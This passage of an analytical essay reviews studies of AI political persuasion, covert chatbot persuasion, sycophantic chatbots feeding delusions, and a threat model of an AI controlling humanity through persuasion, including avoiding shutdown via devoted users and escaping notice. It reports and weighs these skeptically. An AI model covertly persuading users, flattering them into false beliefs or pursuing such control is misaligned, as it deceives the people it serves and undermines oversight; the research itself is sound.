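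The AI was therefore about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater when both wrote the same amount. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants also rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on 100-point scales than at full speed, but their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

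This is evidence against the theory that AI already persuades better than humans do because it understands people more deeply. It is weaker evidence about a future AI that did have a deeper understanding, since no such system took part. The slowed AI also relied on supplying lots of information, and a different approach might suit short messages better.

Throughput depends on knowledge as well as typing speed. Someone who types fast but knows nothing about immigration policy can't produce 37 relevant claims about it, so the AI's broad knowledge helped too. The rules of the experiment also slowed down the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with a library of ready-made answers might close some of the gap, but nobody has tested this.

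An AI can't increase its lead indefinitely by writing more, because the listener has to read it. Seven messages of 294 words come to about 2,000 words, which take an average adult eight or nine minutes to read. The returns also diminish, since each doubling in the number of claims went with roughly the same gain in persuasion across the groups of human and AI persuaders. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. At that rate, an AI would need about 1,500 claims in one conversation to double its effect of 14 points. To do much better, it would have to choose better claims or hold more conversations with the same person.

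### More facts, less accuracy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes some AI persuaders better than others, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further than the message did.

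The number of factual claims was again the best predictor of persuasion, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did the patient, sympathetic style that some canvassers use. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, even when the researchers trained models on people's age, politics and stated reasons. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

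The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when they told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other approaches. They also estimated that an AI combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed with it at the start. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average AI in the study.

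The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models succeeded. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of its claims that were inaccurate by only 2.5 percentage points.

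Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. An inaccurate AI adviser might therefore keep people's trust longer than one would expect, at least until its bad advice harmed them.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to rely on information and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more than others. This study covered only two issues, so it does not outweigh one that covered 707,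 but it suggests that the best approach varies by model.

### What bigger models add

Persuasion has improved more slowly with computing power than some other abilities have, so extra computation alone may not soon make today's results out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models whose initial training had used very different amounts of computation, and found that the persuasive effect grew by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. The gain was only slightly larger, at 1.8 points, among models they had given identical further training. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a hundredfold increase beyond the best models of early 2025 would add only about 3 points to an effect of 10.6. Doubling the effect through scale alone would take more than four million times as much computation.

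The larger gain of 3.5 points from further training comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size. OpenAI has not explained what it changed. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Among commercial models, the study found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a separate model on more than 56,000 past conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. The persuader then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a simple form of the rehearsal that Zvi Mowshowitz imagined, though it looks only one reply ahead. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, but only about 0.6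 points to the effect of commercial ones. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So the method may do more to spread persuasive AI to people with few resources than to improve the best systems.

A model's general ability is at best a rough guide to how persuasive it is. According to Chen and colleagues, Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive of the newest models in both their experiments, and Claude was the most persuasive. Some newer models are clearly more persuasive than earlier ones, though. Hackenburg and Wagner's team describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer in their experiments, which counts against the suggestion that persuasive ability stopped rising in late 2024.

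Comparisons with campaign videos also point to progress. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, found that conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with newer models. The models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points and the video's was 5.9. The second comparison is shakier, because the video failed to load and the researchers had to adapt a figure from their earlier study. (These are percentage points of support, not points on a 100-point scale.)

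A seven-turn conversation takes up far more of someone's attention than a one-minute video, so this is not a fair comparison of skill. But the older model had the same advantage and only matched the video, so it is likely that the newer models really were more persuasive.

### Voters in three elections

Changing how people vote is harder than changing what they think of an obscure policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Petrova, *AI can change political opinions*, 2025). The AI was persuasive even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew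 it would try to persuade them.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports much larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Supporters of Donald Trump moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. The smaller American effect fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation of why campaigns achieve so little in general elections, since few Americans had much left to learn about Trump by late 2024.

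If one voter in 25 switched sides, that would decide many elections, but only if just one side had the AI. In the same experiment, AI systems arguing for Trump also moved Harris supporters towards him.

The effects also faded. A third of the American shift remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and Wagner's team questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave noticeably more when they received a new bonus. A single short chat rarely has any effect after so long, but a ruler could not rely on an effect that small. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase it, but none of these studies tested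 this.

### From opinions to actions

Someone who wants power needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough to make them do so. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

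In the first experiment, talking to an AI about the petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than talking to one about an unrelated topic. They also donated about 8 pence more to the organisation. In the second experiment, the difference in signing was 19.7 points. These are large effects by the standards of research on petitions, comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and often larger.

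The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment and eight approaches in the second. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

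With so few combinations to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. The effects on signing in the second experiment also ranged only from 16 to 24 points, which left little variation to explain. People rarely sign petitions they disagree with, so the results don't mean that opinions have nothing to do with actions. But they show that we can't use a study of opinions to work out which AI, or which style of argument, would be best at getting people to act. This limitation applies to most of the contest with the debaters, where three of the four experiments measured opinions.

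Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased most among those who had. The AI seems to have slightly changed some opponents' views and led many existing supporters to sign.

Suppose 400 people in a town of 1,000 support a new law and 600 oppose it. At first, only 20 of the supporters would come to a demonstration. If an AI raises that number to 120, the law looks far more popular, but 600 people still oppose it. Even an AI that mobilised every supporter could bring out only 400 people, and a similar AI working for the other side could bring out 600.

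Mobilising supporters can still be enough to take power. The Bolsheviks seized Petrograd with the active support of a minority, and in Granovetter's model a few extra rioters can lead a whole crowd to riot. Mobilising supporters is much less useful for holding power over people who disagree. They have to obey, or at least not resist, and a persuader who can't use force has to change what they want. The experiments give little reason to think that AI can do this on anything that requires sacrifice. The most persuasive AI might raise an opponent's rating of a policy from 20 to about 46, which would still leave them slightly against it.

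An AI could try to win people over first and mobilise them afterwards, but it would have to do so before the first effect wore off. Researchers have not tested the two steps together. They have also tested only small actions, such as signing a petition, which takes a few minutes, or donating up to £1 to Save the Children.

### How close humans are to the limit

Trained humans have not reached the limit of persuasion by text. The AI moved people by almost 14 points, compared with 9.7 for champion debaters who had prepared for weeks and practised against it. The experiments do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

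The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that humans are near the limit of what a persuader can do with a given number of words. The tie between the debaters and the slowed AI is consistent with this, as is the small variation among individual humans. But a tie doesn't show that no one could do better. The models gained a little from special training, so at least the weaker ones had some room to improve.

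So far, nobody has found a way to increase an AI's persuasiveness by a very large amount. Special training, personalisation and a hundred times more computation each appear to add about 3 points or less, and the most persuasive combination anyone has estimated reaches about 16 points. These results come from single text conversations with strangers, and an AI that spent a year getting to know someone might do much better. But the results don't support the idea that persuasive power rises steeply with intelligence.

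The best human persuaders may not have taken part, either. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes a typical professional from someone at the human peak, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person or Zhou Enlai negotiating. Debaters are at the peak of a different activity, arguing aloud before judges who have to listen. A politician also has to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI cannot do this. The experiments could not test this claim because the researchers paid their listeners about £12 an hour.

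## How much AI persuasion works outside experiments

Outside experiments, people aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

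The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The smaller effect, from the hidden persuasion, may not be real. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But even if two-thirds of that effect had worn off, the rest would still have been more than three times as large as the effect of the hidden persuasion.

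The hidden chatbot may have had few chances to argue. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and the chatbot moved those users as far as the open conversation did, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Or the policy may have come up with everyone and the hidden arguments been a tenth as effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive, while a label identifying it only as AI made no meaningful difference. Hiding its purpose should therefore have helped Kalla's chatbot, which makes the first explanation more likely.

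Covert persuasion seems to work better on people who have asked for an argument. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI agents that posed as ordinary users on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. People there post an opinion and invite others to change it, so the agents never had to wait for a subject to come up. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the experiment without telling the forum's users, and abandoned it after a public outcry. Their preliminary results suggested that the agents changed people's minds at least three times as often as human commenters did, but the comparison is rough because the researchers had not randomly assigned discussions to humans or AI.

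Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument when the user chooses the subject, but it is weaker when the chatbot raises the subject itself, for example by choosing which news to mention.

Even a tiny effect could matter if one company's chatbot reached enough people. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to the Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is about 500 users in a group of 1,000 adults. If all 500 used the same modified chatbot and half of them opposed a policy, an effect of 1 percentage point among those opponents would change the minds of two or three people. That could decide only an extremely close referendum.

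### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried to start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the use of AI chatbots by the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. The campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot.

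If each of the 400 conversations moved the voter 10 points on a 100-point scale, as in the laboratory studies, the total movement would be 4,000 points, or 0.17 points for each person texted. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of their AI conversations remained after a month, which would leave 0.06 or 0.07 points. If one voter in 25 switched sides, as in the American election experiment, the conversations would win 16 votes.

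The campaign might also lose support among the people who did not reply. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies of AI persuasion require participants to listen and don't consider whether they see such outreach as legitimate. Their experiment in the United States and Britain found that people can penalize campaigns both for using AI and for trying to persuade. If each of the 22,600 people who did not converse with Parsi's chatbot had moved 0.18 points against him out of irritation, that would have cancelled the whole gain.

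Other campaigns had similar response rates. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. In KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at the firm gives a higher response rate, 5 to 10 per cent, which presumably includes people who sent a single word or asked the campaign to stop. Of those who respond, 10 to 20 per cent exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5 to 2 per cent of everyone contacted.

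The same partner says that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay for at least an hour, far longer than the conversations in the laboratory. After 30 to 45 minutes, one woman told the chatbot how she had come to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone. An hour-long conversation might move someone more than 10 points. But even if each of Parsi's 400 conversations had moved the voter by 30 points, the average for everyone texted would be only about half a point.

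Campaigns may gain more from what they learn about voters. Convos, another texting firm, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). A campaign can use the scores to find its supporters and urge them to vote, and the petition experiments suggest that AI is good at mobilising people who already agree.

All these figures are counts of conversations, not votes. To find out how many votes the texts won, a campaign would need a control group of voters it had not texted.

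### What attention costs

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people using AI, compared with 10,000 using traditional methods.

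This saving looks small because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. AI does not remove that cost, even though a conversation with an AI costs almost nothing to produce. Suppose a campaign spends $3 on advertising for each person who starts a conversation, and the AI persuades one in 20 of them. Each persuaded voter then costs $60, even if the AI itself is free. An AI that persuaded one in ten would halve the cost to $30. Greater skill therefore makes each conversation more valuable, but the campaign still has to get people to start one. The true cost may already be lower than Chen and colleagues' estimate, since newer models are more persuasive than the ones in their earlier study.

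Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, but we can't. He thinks this has implications beyond politics, because persuasion is a rare case where we can compare AI's test results with what happens in the world. Many real-world tasks are hard to score, so nobody knows whether AI that does well in tests can do them.

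The midterm results mostly support him. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but the Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won the election.

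Foreign governments had trouble finding an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, who also helped analyse the Reddit experiment, told CNA that most small operations probably fail at this first step.

But we can learn little from these results about conversations with a skilled AI. Many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, and an effect of a point or two could go unnoticed in a landslide. A covert operation that worked well might also remain undiscovered. Few campaigns had tried AI conversations. Convos had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had reached only about half that number. Tadepalli's argument is good evidence that AI persuasion has not yet had a large, visible effect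 on politics, but weaker evidence about what would happen if someone used the best models on a large audience that was already listening.

### Assistants that people already consult

People come to an AI assistant themselves, so it does not have to text strangers to reach them. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that the time a persuader can spend with each person limits how much they can persuade, so an AI that people talk to for hours could have large effects. Some people already consult assistants about political decisions. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT.

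*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to help them choose before Britain's local elections in May 2026, and that one in seven were open to it. The 5 per cent figure is about three times the share of people who talked to Parsi's chatbot, and no campaign had to contact these voters. If an assistant moved each of them by 10 points in the same direction, the average shift across the electorate would be about half a point.

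Chatbots can give skewed advice without anyone intending it. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice. Erikson also warns that a chatbot's owner could deliberately promote certain parties or sell political influence to advertisers.

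So far, ChatGPT seems to lean slightly towards what its users already think. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes a test in five states with close Senate races, in which volunteers sent the same questions from their own ChatGPT accounts with and without memory of past conversations. After the election, turning memory on moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that a chatbot's selective answers might leave people more confident without teaching them much. Answers that match users' existing opinions could harden those opinions, but they would not lead people who disagree with each other towards a goal the AI had chosen.

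An assistant's behaviour can also change quickly. Before the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people seeking voting advice. About a week afterwards, when asked whom people should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616. The share of these answers citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, fell from 78 per cent to zero. The later questions were in the past tense, which may explain some of this. But a company could make a similar change to every user's assistant at once. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that whoever controls a system's political behaviour has a form of political speech that they can alter without notice.

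Daily use therefore removes much, but not all, of the attention problem for the company that runs the assistant and for an AI that could set its own goals. Someone who asks for a recipe is paying attention to the recipe, and may resent a remark about tax policy. This is probably why eight weeks of regular contact had so little effect in Kalla's experiment.

People may also like an assistant's advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could win £97 in a lottery and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some did not discuss it. Participants who got advice preferred the AI's to the human's, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give. With only about 150 people in each group,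 the study could have missed a modest effect. The AI that raised more money than professional canvassers was also trying to raise money, whereas an adviser may only help people carry out a decision they have already made.

### Delusion and attachment

A few people have changed their beliefs far more than anyone did in these experiments. In 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He began with a simple question about pi. The chatbot kept praising his ideas, and he became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked repeatedly whether he was deluded, and it told him he was not.

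OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure how many delusions the chatbot caused or worsened. The share would also have to rise about 700-fold to include half of all users.

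These people also came to believe different things. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will encourage one user's supposed mathematical discovery, another's religious mission and a third's suspicion of the neighbours. To gain power this way, an AI would have to give people beliefs that served its own plan, which is harder than encouraging beliefs they already have. It might need to persuade only a few people if they held important jobs. At OpenAI's rate, about three or four out of 5,000 senior officials would show such signs in a given week, but the AI could not choose which ones, and their colleagues might well notice.

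Attachment seems to be about twice as common. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of them were probably among those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, a warm and often flattering model. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI finally removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. (The share was higher among the paying customers who had the choice.)

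The first campaign shows that a model can win devoted defenders who change a company's decision. Such people could be useful to an AI trying to avoid shutdown. But GPT-4o's defenders were customers OpenAI did not want to lose, and they could not save the model once there were few of them. They also wanted to keep something they enjoyed, which does not show that they would have followed its orders, especially if that required sacrifice.

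Casual use of AI companions is much more common than deep attachment. A 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried one and about half used one at least a few times a month. A persuader could reach a large audience through companions, but the survey does not show that using them changed these teenagers' beliefs.

Heavy use may affect people's lives without controlling them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment on 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, in which a browser extension blocked 36 AI services for a randomly assigned group. Those who lost access became less lonely and spent more time with others. Regular use may therefore replace some human contact, and cults relied on isolation to control their members. But the result also shows that people can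 recover that contact once they stop, which was much harder for someone living in a remote cult settlement. The people most attached to their chatbots may also have been the least willing to take part in the experiment.

### Several AIs on different sides

Brooks lost faith in his discovery when he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real. ChatGPT then wrote that it had misled him. Gemini was enough to end the delusion because Brooks chose to ask it and it had no history of agreeing with him.

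In an election, each side can have its own AI. In the American experiment, the AI supporting Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her, while, according to CBS News, the AI supporting Trump moved Harris supporters only 2.3 points towards him. If the electorate were evenly divided and everyone talked to the other side's AI, the average shift would be about 0.85 points towards Harris, compared with 2 points if only her side had an AI. Competition would remove more than half of her advantage, but the side with the more persuasive AI would still gain something. The experiment did not test what happens when the same person hears both.

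Another experiment came closer to testing this. Washington University in St. Louis's news service reports that researchers asked 4,293 American voters to read an article promoting a false rumour about elections. Beforehand, some read a short AI-written article warning about the rumour, while others read about remote work. On a 10-point scale, belief in the rumour rose by 0.43 points among those who weren't warned and fell slightly among those who were. Overall, the warning reduced belief by 0.55 points, but only 0.17 points of that remained a week later.

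AI can help people resist persuasion, but the protection fades just as persuasion does. The researchers knew which rumour was coming and had accurate information from a government agency. A defender facing a new rumour would have to find out about it, then reach people before the rumour did and, like a persuader, get their attention.

Campaigns are also competing to influence AI assistants. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board whose race seemed unfamiliar to chatbots. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, to give the chatbots a source. The profiles made the chatbots' answers more accurate, but someone could use the same method to fill their sources with propaganda. If rival assistants all relied on those sources, checking one assistant's answer against another's would not expose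 the propaganda.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that a second AI also has to be able to spot the deception. Brooks's case was easy because he could describe his whole theory to Gemini. A politician whose assistant had quietly left out an important report would not know to ask about it.

People may also avoid an AI that disagrees with them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* simulated 7,500 conversations and found that whether a user received agreement, argument or silence on abortion and Catalan independence depended heavily on the assistant. If people chose whichever assistant agreed with them, few would hear the other side, and companies would have a commercial reason to make their assistants agreeable. An assistant that kept arguing with its users would lose them to a competitor, which would make it harder for any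 one AI to lead everyone in the same direction.

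## What would have to be true to control most of humanity

An AI that controlled most of humanity would have to lead more than four billion people to a result it had chosen, and do so reliably. If it had only persuasion to work with, at least eight things would have to be true:

1. It can reach most people.
2. They keep paying attention to it.
3. It has a large effect on each person.
4. It works across cultures and temperaments.
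5. The effects last.
6. People act on them even against their own interests.
7. No equally capable rival is persuading them of something else.
8. People do not notice what is happening and put a stop to it together.

### How far the evidence goes

ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, reached only about a tenth of humanity each week in late 2025. Roughly a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet. Many internet users come across AI without seeking it out. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of American adults, depending on the question, had used AI for election information, while 65 per cent at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results. A cleverer AI might attract more users, but its reach would depend mostly on its owner's market share and on which governments let it operate.

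Some chatbots already hold people's attention for a long time. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot that had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its makers say conversations with it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when people texted one another. But those users wanted company. When a congressional campaign's chatbot texted voters about politics, fewer than one in fifty had a conversation with it. Greater intelligence would probably make an AI better company, but it would also improve competing products.

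A conversation with an AI moves opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and using larger models has added little. A participant in the discussion of *my brush with superhuman persuasion* expects much larger effects once a company trains an AI to persuade a large population of real users, for example to sell them products. Such training would require customers and money more than intelligence. In 2021 Beth Barnes, an AI-safety researcher, calculated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats with people paid $20 an hour. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their persuaders, but nobody knows how much the extra data would help.

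In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI clearly beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups compared. However, everyone in the study had signed up to take surveys, and the largest experiments have taken place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, which together hold about 6 per cent of humanity. Intelligence would probably help more with this condition than with any other, since one system can learn many languages and what people care about in each culture, but it could not make unwilling people talk to the system.

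Only about a seventh of the effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. Barnes suggests this fading may not matter if people trust the AI above other sources and return to it before the effect wears off. How long the AI's influence lasted would then depend on its record as an adviser and whether people kept using it.

The evidence that AI can persuade people to make an effort or a sacrifice is much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could get many more people to sign a petition. They also gave participants a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. People may also act in ways the persuader did not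 want. *Artificial Influence* gives the example of Upton Sinclair, who wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but whose readers demanded safer food instead. A more intelligent AI might predict such reactions better, but intelligence alone does not provide the isolation, comradeship and discipline through which cults and armies have obtained real sacrifice.

Several companies already have persuasive AI. Chen and colleagues tested seven models from four companies, and no company was far ahead of all the others. Intelligence would help an AI defeat its rivals only if they lacked it. *Artificial Influence* lists other possible advantages, including money, personal data, access to AI experts, and laws that restrict some competitors more than others.

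Rivals could also make people harder to convert. Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion to help ideologies keep their followers as well as win new ones, leaving fewer but stronger ideologies. Barnes feared that people might end up in isolated groups that could no longer cooperate. That would be bad, but it would also be a serious obstacle to anyone trying to control all of the groups.

A collective reaction could begin with a simple warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand made people harder for an AI to persuade. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them also weakens its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found this even for 60 policy positions chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them. But someone has to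 discover that a warning is needed. A more intelligent AI might hide its aims better, though a campaign aimed at billions of people would give them many chances to notice it.

Greater intelligence would probably help most with differences between cultures, and somewhat with attention and the size of the effect. The other conditions depend mainly on who deploys the AI, how many people use it, why they trust it and what its competitors can do.

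### Multiplying the chances

If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all eight are met is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

| Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all eight |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 92 per cent |

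To have a 95 per cent chance of success, an AI would need about a 99.4 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions. A low chance of meeting even one condition could make failure likely. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of seven conditions and a 10 per cent chance of meeting the eighth, its overall chance of success would be about 9 per cent.

Nobody knows the probabilities, and this calculation does not prove that control is impossible. Almost anything looks unlikely if we divide it into enough steps. A wedding needs a venue, an official, rings, food, music, transport, guests and a willing couple. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being there, most weddings would fail. In practice, most go ahead because couples can replace what falls through, such as by finding another caterer when the first one cancels.

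The eight conditions depend on one another. With a 90 per cent chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting all eight could be as high as 90 per cent if they always failed together, or as low as 20 per cent if no two ever failed at the same time. A company whose assistant most of the world used every day would have access, some attention and a lead over its rivals all at once. Other conditions work against each other. An AI with enormous effects on people would probably alarm the public sooner, while one that worked slowly enough to escape notice would give its rivals time to catch up.

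An AI could also learn from a failure and try again. If each attempt had a 43 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 94 per cent. But being exposed could stop the AI from trying again, and an AI that failed because of an equally good rival would face the same rival again.

### From a tenth to a majority

Suppose the AI wants people to accept something that only 10 per cent support. To win a majority, it has to raise support by more than 40 percentage points. The largest effect Chen and colleagues found was 20 points. If the AI could repeat that effect on a view this unpopular, support would rise to 30 per cent.

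One result looks much better for the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who had talked to a human persuader. If the AI persuaded the same share of the 90 per cent who opposed its view, and kept all its existing supporters, total support would rise from 10 to 53 per cent.

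That is probably far too optimistic. Some of those opponents would have changed their answer the second time without any persuasion, and the debaters had chosen policies they thought were easy to argue for. People probably oppose something more firmly when nearly everyone rejects it. The gain would also fade. If it shrank as much as the average effect did over the following months, only about 6 of the 43 points would remain.

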